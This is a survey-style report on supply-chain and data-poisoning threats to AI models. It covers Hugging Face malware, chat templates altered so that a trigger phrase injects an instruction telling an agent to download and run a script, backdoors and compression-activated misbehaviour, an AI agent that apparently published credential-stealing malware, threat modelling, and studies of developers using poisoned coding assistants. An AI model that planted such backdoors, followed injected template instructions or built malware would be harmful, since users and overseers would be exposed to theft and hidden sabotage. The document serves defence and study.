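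The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, so the download count is a poor guide to the number of victims. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns and looked auto-generated.

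HiddenLayer found the attack by examining the repository's code, then used its monitoring data to find six more repositories with a nearly identical script. The discovery did not involve testing the model's outputs, and the attack could steal a victim's passwords even if the victim never ran a model.

In November, an AI agent published malware of this kind. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog. A new account uploaded a supposed Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the machine that had made it and posted the agent's own access key and database password online. The account's next upload had no weights, so it had no model outputs to test. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found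 no sign of a real victim.

Düzgün's five models are closer to the backdoors in earlier experiments, because their uploaders tampered with the chat template. They belong to two campaigns, with 2,428 downloads between them. (The word "victims" in the title is a stretch, since one person can download a file several times and never run it.)

In the larger campaign, the uploader attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of two GGUF files. Software that loads such files ignores anything after the weights, so the models behaved normally and no output test could have revealed the program. On 26 November, the uploader changed both templates to instruct the models to begin every answer with a command that would unpack the hidden program if a user copied and ran it. After that change, asking the model almost any question would have shown that something was wrong.

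In the other three models, a trigger in the user's message made the template add a fake system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the trigger was a two-word phrase that begins many ordinary questions. A tester who gave an agent a few such questions and watched its commands would probably have caught the attack.

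Victims type the phrase anyway, as they do Hu's ordinary-text trigger. Output tests could therefore have worked, but Düzgün found all five models by scanning files, so the case is not evidence that anyone used such tests.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), by the German technology site KIberblick, reports that one of the files was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by comparing hashes, without downloading or running the model.

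All five models were advertised as uncensored, meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. People who want one have to trust whoever altered it. Comparing its weights with those of the original model is little help, because removing the safeguards changes the weights anyway.

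The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, the largest site for agent skills. Some stole credentials, and others used people's agents to mine cryptocurrency.

### Accounts, packages and infrastructure

Attackers can also exploit trust that someone else has built. Zhao and colleagues describe how an attacker could use leaked access tokens to publish files from a reputable account, or register the abandoned name of a model or dataset that people still use. Attackers can exploit the same kind of trust by buying an expired domain.

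An attacker who breaks into a model-sharing site might be able to replace files from many developers at once. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that a site on which thousands of pipelines depend can be broken into, though it is not evidence that the agents altered any models. An output test would detect a replaced model only if it behaved differently on the test questions, but comparing the file's hash with that of a trusted copy would reveal any change.

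Attackers can also use software packages, because a package that runs during training can alter the data, the code or the weights. HiddenLayer has reported on a supply-chain attack involving LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. It also found that a server used in the Privacy Filter attack had earlier hosted malware linked to a fake package on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. The same people may therefore be attacking both model-sharing sites and package sites, though HiddenLayer describes the link only as possible.

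The malware in the Hugging Face cases described above targeted credentials or control of a computer, not training runs. But stolen credentials could give an attacker access to a company's training data or saved models. A theft that looks like ordinary crime could therefore be the first step in poisoning, and investigators who look only at the stolen credentials might never check the datasets.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, tried to work out which stages of the pipeline attackers target most. They compiled 93 threats:

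- 26 came from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.
- 12 came from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm.
- 55 came from research papers.

One study used a language model to extract attack techniques, weaknesses and pipeline stages from more than 300 papers. In these papers, the most targeted stages were testing, use of the finished model, training and data collection.

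This ranking covers known threats and doesn't measure how often attacks happen. Since 59% of the threats come from papers, it partly reflects what researchers choose to study. The classification also contains mistakes. For example, Foundjem and colleagues list GPT-2, which is a transformer, as a convolutional network, a type mostly used for images. Their survey of 854 machine-learning code repositories may be more useful to a defender. The most common weaknesses it found were ordinary software faults, such as failing to check inputs properly, so an intruder may not need any machine-learning technique to reach a training system.

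### Text published to influence models

People discovered what users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay by reading its public posts.

Since then, attention has moved to text that people publish so that future models will train on it. Hershkovitz describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked influence operation that has placed manipulated content on the open web and in several language editions of Wikipedia. The pages are public, so researchers can study the network without testing any model.

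The network's effect on models is disputed and much harder to establish. A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may have learned it in training or found it through a web search. On an obscure subject, the network may have written most of the available material, so a chatbot could cite it even if nobody had targeted chatbots. Hershkovitz's summary describes how the material could reach a model but doesn't measure its effect.

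Output tests work well for this question because the testers know which claims to ask about. They could ask a model the same questions with its search tool on and off. If the false claims disappear when the tool is off, the model was probably repeating its search results. If they remain, the testers would need access to the training data to find out whether the model learned them from the network or from other sources. They could also compare the results with those from a model trained before the network published a claim.

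Activists instead want to make the models useless, at a huge risk of collateral damage, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. They publicise their campaign, so nobody has to test a model to detect it. If it worked, the damage would resemble that of the dictionary attack on spam filters, and ordinary quality tests should reveal it. Large developers can filter their data and compare new models with old ones. Small developers and academics who train on the same web pages may have weaker filters, so they could suffer more than the companies the activists are targeting.

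### Whether anyone has planted a backdoor through training data

Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical and gives four main cases. Two are research studies. In one, Carlini and colleagues studied LAION and Wikipedia without poisoning any public data. The other, from 2018, examined poisoned data in a clinical model for the blood thinner warfarin. The other two cases, Tay and the Pravda network, are real incidents, but neither is known to involve a hidden trigger.

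As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of a deployed model with a backdoor that an attacker planted through its training data. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and the later scans and incident reports don't describe one. Düzgün's three triggered models come close, but their trigger was in the template. The backdoor category in the database that Nguyen and colleagues used covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, not behaviour learned from poisoned data.

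How much this silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a real case. Suppose somebody thinks there is a probability $p$ that at least one deployed model has such a backdoor, and a probability $r$ that a report would have appeared by now if so. After seeing no report, they should lower their estimate to

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

If $p$ is 20% and $r$ is 90%, the new estimate is about 2%. If $r$ is only 5%, it is still about 19%.

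The value of $r$ is probably low, because the public learns of a backdoor only if somebody triggers it or finds it in a search, recognises the result as more than an ordinary mistake, traces it to the training data and publishes the finding. If each of these four steps had an even chance of happening, the public would hear of about one case in 16. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, and a company that found a backdoor might prefer to fix it quietly. Malware is easier to confirm because investigators can examine the program and see where it sends stolen data.

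When $r$ is low, the absence of reports is only weak evidence that hidden backdoors are rare, but a low $r$ is not evidence that they are common. The estimate therefore has to rest on other evidence, including what attackers stand to gain. A thief who uploads a malicious script can steal passwords the same day. A contributor who poisons web pages may wait months for a developer to train on them, without knowing whether the backdoor will survive or who will use the model. Ordinary criminals therefore have little reason to poison training data. A government that wants access to a rival's systems might be more patient, and would also take more care to avoid detection.

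Developers could make the lack of reported cases more informative by searching their own training data for planted triggers and publishing the results, even when they find nothing.

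## How analysts map the threats to a training and serving pipeline

There are few reported attacks on training data to learn from, so a company that wants to protect its model has to work out from its own system where somebody could tamper with it. Threat analysis is a procedure for doing this. Methods vary, but most include these steps:

1. Draw the flow of data, from every outside source to every place where the model's output has an effect.
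2. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parties with different levels of trust.
3. List the assets, meaning whatever the company wants to protect.
4. Ask what an attacker could do at each boundary and to each asset.
5. Rank the threats.
6. Give each threat a control, which makes the attack harder, and a check, which would show that it had happened.

Once a team has listed a check for each threat, it can see which threats its output tests would detect and which need other evidence.

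### Six questions for every part of the diagram

The fourth step is the hardest because its question is so open. STRIDE, a method that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft, replaces that question with six narrower ones, one for each category of threat in its acronym. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes how analysts take each element of a data-flow diagram and ask whether any of the six categories applies to it.

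Mauri and Damiani adapt the method to machine learning in *STRIDE-AI*. They pair each category with the property an attack would violate, and redefine those properties for models. The examples in the last column are for a coding assistant.

| Category | What the attacker does | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | Authenticity | Uploads a model under a well-known developer's name |
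| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity | Edits the fine-tuning examples |
| Repudiation | Does something and denies it | Non-repudiation | Changes the system prompt where no log records who did it |
| Information disclosure | Exposes sensitive data | Confidentiality | Gets the assistant to repeat a password from its training data |
| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads the system | Availability | Spoils the training data until the answers are useless |
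| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they shouldn't have | Authorisation | Plants a document that makes the assistant run commands |

One attack can fit several categories. Mauri and Damiani count a model as available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise, so a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish counts as both tampering and denial of service. This overlap does little harm, because the categories are meant to help analysts think of threats.

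Mauri and Damiani find threats by looking at how each asset can fail. For example, developers use validation data to decide when to stop training, and altering a single item in it may be enough to stop training too early. An attacker who adds the right examples to the test data can also make a model's measured accuracy very different from its accuracy in use, so developers who rely on output tests need to protect them too.

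They tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for a European renewable-energy provider. An attacker could tamper with one of its assets, the labelled training data, by adding false records or changing the labels on real ones. A device at each power station signs its sensor readings, so the analysts could rule out false records. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures don't protect them.

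The same paper's general table of assets doesn't list integrity among the properties of raw data, though the case study does. An analyst who relied on the general table would not ask whether raw data could be tampered with.

The definition of tampering has a more important gap. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as protection from changes and additions by *unauthorised* third parties, but a contributor often has permission. Anyone may post in a public forum, and the developer chooses to collect the posts. On a strict reading of the definition, poisoning the data through such posts does not violate integrity.

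*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, tells analysts to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and whoever supplied it. The analysts then ask who can contribute to the data, how the team would notice poisoning, whether the team could trace a bad record to when it entered the dataset, and whether the team could return to an earlier model. They also ask how they would attack their own data sources if they wanted to harm a competitor.

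Marshall and colleagues rate targeted poisoning as critical and indiscriminate poisoning one level lower, as important. This fits the earlier evidence that people notice a generally degraded model sooner. Their advice on detection is more dated. They describe poisoned examples as outliers and suggest measuring daily changes in the data's distribution. That could catch a large number of strange records, like the dictionary emails sent to spam filters, but it would probably miss the slanted answers in Das's experiments, because each reads like an ordinary opinion.

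Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, criticises Microsoft's documents in a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He would not generally expect analysts using STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks unless they had special training. These attacks make small changes to an input so that a model produces a wrong output.

The same is probably true of attacks that compression activates. An analyst who applied STRIDE to the compression step would ask whether an attacker could alter the tool or its output, but would be unlikely to ask whether an unaltered tool, working correctly, could activate misbehaviour that someone had hidden in the weights. Analysts need to know that this is possible before they can include it in a threat diagram.

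### What the catalogues add

Analysts can get some of that knowledge from published lists. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group in Virginia, published one in 2020, using architectural risk analysis, which looks for weaknesses in a system's design, component by component. According to Mauri and Damiani, the institute found 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system and picked out a top ten. A generic design is a good place to start because most pipelines share its parts, but it doesn't include details specific to one company, such as who can edit its wiki.

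MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks by tactic, the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a system, and by technique, a way of achieving that goal. It also includes mitigations and case studies. The September 2025 version has 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives a newer count of 170 techniques and 57 case studies. If the 170 includes sub-techniques, the catalogue has grown by about half. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that much of the new material covers agents and language models.

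ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique; "feasible", for instance, means that the technique has worked in research. A small team can filter by grade to concentrate on attacks that criminals already use. However, nobody has publicly confirmed an attack that put a backdoor into a deployed model through its training data, so a team that hides every technique without a real incident could hide this threat too. The previous section gave reasons to expect few reports even if such attacks were happening.

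Many steps in an attack on a pipeline are ordinary hacking, such as stealing a password, so analysts also need MITRE's general catalogue, ATT&CK. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October release added techniques that focus on AI.

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each kind of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. A supplier and a customer who both use this identifier can be sure they mean the same thing by "backdoor", a word that also covers malicious code in a model's files. The index has no separate entry for misbehaviour that compression activates, so an analyst who read only the index could miss it, although the document discusses compressed models among its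 open challenges.

The 2025 edition is the latest final one. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. The public can comment until 18 December. (People searching for it should know that NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".)

OWASP's guide is especially practical because it links threats to named controls. It recommends storing training data in separate areas with restricted access and having different people write, review and deploy changes to an agent's system prompt. It also points out trust boundaries that are easy to leave off a diagram. A team that merges somebody else's adapter or uses an outside service to convert a model lets another party shape the weights, even if the team did all the training itself.

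These lists are probably most useful after the team has drawn the diagram. A team that starts with the lists may spend its time on attacks that don't apply to its system and never ask about the system's unusual parts.

### One company's pipeline

Suppose a software company wants a coding assistant for its engineers. Its pipeline works like this:

1. An engineer downloads an open-weight coding model from a sharing site.
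2. A script combines a public dataset of coding problems with the company's past support tickets.
3. A training job fine-tunes the model on the combined data.
4. A tool compresses the new weights to 4 bits.
5. A test suite runs, and a manager approves the release.
6. The serving software adds a chat template, a system prompt and pages from the company wiki to each request.
7. The assistant proposes code, and an engineer reviews it before it goes into the product.

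The model and the public dataset come from outside. Customers write much of the text in the tickets, even though the tickets sit in the company's own system, so anyone who can open a ticket can write training data. The wiki has a similar problem if it includes copies of public software manuals.

Permissions can create less visible boundaries. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) describes a user with few rights in the data versioning system but many in the software deployment system. In this company, a contractor who can't edit the dataset might still be able to edit the script that chooses which dataset to use. The diagram should therefore record who can change each step as well as each file.

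Microsoft recommends starting with assets instead of attacks, and it counts users' safety and their trust in the system as assets. For this company, the most important asset is arguably the product that customers install. An assistant that puts a security hole in the product could harm thousands of people who have never used the assistant, while one that is rude to engineers is a nuisance.

Here are eight of the threats that an analysis might find:

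| Threat | Attacker's access | Effect | What an output test would show | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the model's files | Uploads files to the sharing site | Steals passwords when an engineer loads the model | Nothing, because the theft doesn't depend on the answers | A scan of the files, or network traffic while they load in isolation |
| Altered chat template | Re-uploads a copy of a popular model | Adds a hidden instruction when a request contains a certain phrase | Normal answers, unless a test includes the phrase | A comparison with the original developer's template |
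| Backdoor in the base model | Trains or alters the published weights | Writes insecure code after a trigger | Normal benchmark scores, though a search for a known vulnerability might find it | A hash, if someone altered the original developer's release |
| Misbehaviour that compression activates | Trains or alters the published weights | Writes insecure code in ordinary use | Normal code at full precision, insecure code from the compressed copy | Differences in internal activity between the two copies |
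| Poisoned public dataset | Contributes examples | Writes insecure code in certain contexts | Normal or better scores, though a search for a known vulnerability might find it | Insecure code in the examples, and a record of who added them |
| Poisoned tickets | Opens tickets as a customer | Recommends a software package that the attacker controls | The package, if testers ask about the right subject and check package names | An unfamiliar package that appears in tickets from a few accounts |
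| Poisoned wiki page | Edits the wiki or a public manual that it copies | Gives bad advice when the system retrieves the page | Bad advice, if a test question retrieves the page | A log of retrieved pages, and the wiki's edit history |
| Altered test suite | Edits the tests or their results | Lets a faulty model pass | A false pass | Results from a separately stored copy of the tests |

The company then has to rank the threats. Malicious code in the files should probably come first, because criminals already use this attack, it does serious harm, and scanning a file takes little effort. The backdoor in the base model is harder to rank. It could do just as much harm and tests might miss it, but there is much less evidence that anyone uses this attack.

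Analysts then assign each threat a control and a check. For the altered template, the control could be a rule that engineers download models only from the original developer's account, and the check could be to compare templates automatically before each release. Sometimes the company has to accept a risk. For instance, a hash would show that the weights match the developer's release, but not that the developer was honest. If the company decides to trust the developer, it should record that decision so the next analyst knows someone considered the question.

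### An attack tree for the poisoned tickets

A table row gives the start and end of an attack but not the steps between them. Analysts can draw those steps as an attack tree, a technique that the security expert Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the steps that lead to it branch out below. Some steps are alternatives, while others are all required.

For the poisoned tickets, a small tree looks like this:

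- **The attacker's package gets into the company's product** (all four of these have to happen)
  - Poisoned tickets enter the training data (either route is enough)
    - The attacker opens tickets as a customer
    - The attacker takes over an employee's account and edits old tickets
  - The model learns to recommend the package
  - An engineer asks the assistant about the relevant subject
  - The engineer accepts the package

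If several necessary events are independent, the probability that they all happen is the product of their probabilities. If two alternatives are independent and succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

Suppose that opening tickets as a customer has a 50% chance of getting poison into the data and taking over an account has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the model learns the recommendation with probability 20%, an engineer asks about the subject with probability 80%, and the engineer accepts the package with probability 30%. The attack then succeeds with probability

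$$\left[1-(0.5)(0.9)\right]\times 0.2\times 0.8\times 0.3 \approx 2.6\%.$$

The company could remove customers' text from the tickets before training, which would close the first route and lower the probability to about 0.5%. Or it could let engineers install only packages from an approved list. If this cut the chance of accepting the package from 30% to 1%, the attack would succeed about 0.09% of the time.

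The approved list works better here because it acts at a step that both routes require. It would also help if a poisoned wiki page or a backdoored base model recommended the package, since an engineer would still have to install it. It wouldn't help if the assistant wrote insecure code that used no new package.

These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. The events also may not be independent. An attacker who can no longer poison tickets as a customer may put more effort into stealing an employee's account, which would make the 10% estimate too low. The tree is better for comparing controls than for predicting attacks, and even the comparison is worth repeating with different probabilities.

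An output test can also interrupt this attack. If testers ask about the subject before release and check every package the assistant suggests, they may find the problem before an engineer does. The attacker can't easily prevent this by choosing a very obscure subject, because engineers would be unlikely to ask about it either.

### What people decide and what software can do

The diagram doesn't determine which parties to distrust, so someone has to decide. If the company distrusted everyone, it couldn't download a model or hire an engineer. It might reasonably trust the original developer but not the people who re-upload copies, in which case comparing hashes is a sensible check. A defence ministry might not trust a foreign developer at all, so a matching hash would do little to reassure it.

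People also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend a level because it depends so much on the application. That decision affects what testers look for. CodeScan, for example, can search a model for insecure code only after somebody has listed the vulnerabilities that matter.

Analysts also have to decide when to stop listing threats. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes a diagramming tool that automatically found 96 threats to one system. The list was a useful reminder of things people forget, but it was repetitive and somewhat overwhelming. At 15 minutes each, 96 threats would take a team 24 hours to discuss. Analysts can reasonably stop when every boundary has at least one serious threat paired with a check, and new ideas only repeat threats that the existing checks would catch. Deciding when they have reached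 that point is also a judgement, and a team with a deadline will be tempted to make it too early.

Language models can now do more of the preparation than these older tools. Much of the information for a data-flow diagram is in deployment scripts, configuration files and access lists, which a model can read far faster than a person. The model can then draft the diagram, suggest threats at each boundary and look up similar attacks. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter described a version of ATLAS that links its entries in a graph, and plans for an AI agent that would use the graph. MITRE ATLAS now has a public repository for an agent that answers questions from this graph.

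Analysts can also use models to help keep the catalogues up to date. Foundjem and colleagues used one to extract attack techniques from research papers, and reported threats that ATLAS didn't cover at the time, such as new ways of stealing commercial models through their public interfaces. They also trained a network to estimate each threat's severity. But their work contains the mistake about GPT-2 mentioned earlier, so someone who knows the subject needs to check such results.

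A model given only the company's files would also miss facts that nobody has written down. The files could show that a contractor has access to the training script, but not that the contractor is about to lose a legal dispute with the company. They might show that the assistant writes code for a billing system but omit that a hospital depends on that system.

Using a model for threat analysis also adds a trust boundary. If the model reads tickets, wiki pages or the documentation that comes with a downloaded model, an attacker could put instructions in that text to leave out a threat. The company can reduce this risk by giving the model the structure of the pipeline without the outside text, and by having a person compare the finished diagram with the access lists.

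### Incomplete lists, subjective scores and old diagrams

No list of threats is complete. Vassilev and colleagues say that their terminology isn't meant to be exhaustive, and the table for the coding assistant has no row for a software library that changes the weights during training. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. It is about prompts, so for lists of threats it is at most an analogy.

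But a list of attacks can be useful without being complete, because many checks don't depend on knowing the attack. Comparing a file's hash with that of the approved version reveals any change to the file, including one that nobody has thought of. A log of who edited the dataset helps with every kind of poisoned example. A company can also make a complete list of its data sources and the people who can change each step, even if it can't list everything they might do.

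Hashes and edit logs would not reveal misbehaviour that compression activates, because such an attack doesn't require anyone to change a file after the company has downloaded it. Before researchers described these attacks, a careful team could have completed the whole procedure and missed them, though it might still have caught one by testing the compressed copy for ordinary reasons.

Threat rankings depend on who does the scoring. Mauri and Damiani use DREAD, which scores a threat from 1 to 10 on five criteria: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. They gave tampering with the training data an average of 4.4 and spoofing 4.0. They scored tampering 7 for damage, and a colleague who scored it 5 but agreed on everything else would have ranked the two threats equally. They acknowledge that raters often disagree and that security experts no longer recommend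 relying on DREAD alone.

Averaging can also hide a severe threat. A backdoor that gave an attacker control of customers' computers might score 10 for damage but only 2 on each of the other criteria, because it is hard to plant and to use. Its average would be 3.6, lower than the averages of both threats that Mauri and Damiani scored. Anthropic's auditing agent made a similar mistake when it averaged a few damning transcripts with thousands of harmless ones.

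Microsoft uses a table that describes kinds of attack and assigns each a severity level. This leaves less room for disagreement, but the table covers only deliberate attacks, and Mauri and Damiani say that such tables can be hard to explain to people outside security. A simpler remedy is to assess damage separately and require a check for any threat that would do unacceptable damage, however unlikely it seems. The exact order of threats also matters less when checks are quick. Comparing two templates takes minutes, so the company can do it without first settling whether the threat ranks third or sixth.

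The last objection is that the diagram goes out of date. If the company connects its assistant to a new document store, or lets it run commands instead of only proposing code, the old analysis no longer describes the system. A document that could cause bad advice before the change might now cause a harmful action. Microsoft recommends giving agents with tools only the access they need and asking a person to confirm high-risk actions, but a company won't know to do this unless someone notices that its assistant is now an agent.

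The catalogues change as well, and an analysis from September 2025 would predate many of the techniques now in ATLAS. In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented Vassilev's proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Analysts can apply this to threat analysis by deciding in advance which changes will reopen it. These should include a new data source, base model, compression method or tool.

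Software can help enforce the rule. OWASP recommends recording a fingerprint of the approved weights and comparing it with that of the weights in use before each deployment and update. The company could do the same for its template, system prompt and list of data sources. A mismatch might mean that somebody has tampered with the system, but more often a colleague will probably have made a legitimate change and forgotten to update the diagram.

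## Surveys and user studies of the people who do this work

A threat diagram is only useful if somebody draws it, recognises the attacks that matter and follows them up. Researchers have asked practitioners whether they do this, and have tested how well people find threats and how often developers notice that a poisoned coding assistant is giving them insecure code.

### What practitioners fear and what they test for

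For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of security, and asked which attack from a list would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, four chose backdoors, and six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. The researchers suggest that Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have made poisoning memorable.

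Despite this fear, only three of the 28 organisations secured their machine-learning systems. Another 22 did not, and the other three gave no satisfactory answer. Nobody chose a supply-chain attack as the worst threat, although 26 organisations built their models with other people's toolkits or services. Many security analysts assumed that the popular toolkits were already safe from such attacks.

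In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. Participants again rated poisoning highest when given short descriptions of attacks. Before they saw the descriptions, however, they had named poisoning as a pressing concern only seven times, and ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times. The descriptions also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Participants rated it below the real attacks, but some were still very concerned about it, so a high rating doesn't always mean someone understands the threat.

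Two participants described poisoning that had happened to them, one of them only vaguely. The other said that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work. This harmed the models, though nothing suggests that it created a backdoor.

Participants who dismissed poisoning most often did so because outsiders couldn't reach their data. That can be a good reason. One participant's training data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, which are much harder to poison than a web forum. But the people who sabotaged the labels already had access to the data, because labelling it was their job.

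For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out what they do about attacks on machine-learning models. Nearly half didn't know about these attacks. Only one had tested a model for them before release, and none monitored a model for them in use. Several tried to break their models with odd inputs, but they were looking for unintentional errors. One participant compared current data with the previous month's, which might happen to reveal crude poisoning.

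Poisoning is also easy to overlook when different teams handle the data and the model. Several data scientists didn't know how their data had been collected, and one data engineer knew little about the models that would be trained on the data. One participant's team received data from the client and trained on it.

Companies may be better protected than these interviews suggest. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 15 practitioners, eight of whom mentioned a defence specific to machine learning. Teams often used such defences routinely in the pipeline and didn't think of them as security. A team that checks labels for quality might therefore remove some poisoned data and still tell an interviewer that it has no defence against poisoning.

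#### Who is responsible

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners between July and October 2020 for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. They found that 24% had never heard of any of four attacks on models, including poisoning. In most cases someone was responsible for securing the models, but some companies of every size had no one in that role. One participant relied on cloud providers to store the data and train the models, and hoped their default security was enough.

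Only one participant in Mink and colleagues' study had a dedicated team for handling attacks on models. Others said the job belonged to security programmers, IT staff, web developers or the company's owner, whether or not those people knew anything about machine learning. Some organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study expected their service providers to handle it. A poisoned dataset could go unchecked because each person assumes that somebody else has checked it.

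#### Newer and smaller studies

Two more recent studies give little reason to think practice has changed much, but both are small. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people in industry. One said the processes for acquiring and cleaning data do very little to determine whether the data is malicious, and another raised the risk of poisoning.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They recruited some of them at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. Respondents with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models. This is plausible, and Grosse's much larger survey also found more concern among people who knew about such attacks, but a sample of 12 is too small to establish it. The paper's text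 is also inconsistent with its table about whether education or work experience in privacy is associated with greater concern.

None of these samples represents the whole industry. Only 94 of the 1,471 people who opened Boenisch's survey finished it. They had read in the introduction that it was about security, so they were probably more interested in the subject than average, and the true rate of ignorance may be above 24%. Mink's team avoided this problem by not mentioning security when recruiting, but it found its participants on a freelancing site, and freelancers may not know what a client's security team does. The surveys also provide very little information about the few companies that train the largest models.

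### How many threats analysts find

Researchers who test threat analysts usually want two numbers:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct threats reported}}{\text{all threats reported}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct threats reported}}{\text{all real threats}}.$$

A team can have perfect precision and still miss the most important attack. Recall accounts for missed threats, but to calculate it, researchers need a complete list of real threats, which is hard to produce even for a small system.

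A 2015 study by Scandariato and colleagues measured students' precision, recall and speed with STRIDE. According to *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), the students were fairly precise but slow.

Later work compared applying STRIDE to each element of the diagram with applying it to the interactions between elements. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), participants drew a diagram and filled in a form for each threat, and the researchers compared the forms with their own list of correct answers. A participant who picked the right element but the wrong STRIDE category got no credit. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that teams that looked at interactions did better. But the replication didn't count missed threats, so it can't show whether either method produces a complete list.

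*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) is more realistic because its participants worked in the car industry. One team used STRIDE, and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats.

| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Correct and high-priority | 4 | 8 |

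The STRIDE team's precision is 100% if vague threats are left out and 44% if they count as wrong. The researchers called a threat vague if the team hadn't identified an attack scenario or a weakness. An entry such as "someone could tamper with the training data" would probably be vague. It applies to almost any pipeline and doesn't help anyone choose which check to run. Only one team used each method, so the differences could easily come from the people rather than the method.

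Other comparisons are also inconclusive. In one experiment, analysts found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which describe ways to abuse a system, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Another study found that a visual method worked better than a textual one, but its replication found them equivalent. A company would probably gain more by choosing analysts who know about poisoning than by searching for the best diagramming method.

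Researchers have also begun to study whether language models can help with threat analysis. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* is a registered report, which sets out the method before the main experiment. The proposed experiment tests whether diagrams and language models help people judge if a suggested threat is real. Even a good result wouldn't show that a model can replace an analyst, because analysts also have to think of threats that nobody has suggested.

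### Developers who use a poisoned assistant

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, tested whether professional developers would notice insecure suggestions. They recruited 30 developers from three companies, including 12 who worked mainly in security, and divided them into three groups of ten. One group had a poisoned tool that completed code as they typed. Another had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description in English. The third had no AI tool but could search the web.

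Each developer had to encrypt some personal data, look up records in a database and find the internet address of a website. The researchers didn't tell them that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security. The table shows the share of developers in each group whose code had each flaw. The figures in brackets show the share who had accepted the flaw from the poisoned tool.

| Flaw | Completion tool | Generation tool | No tool |
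|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11% |
| Database open to injected commands | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
| System open to injected commands | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

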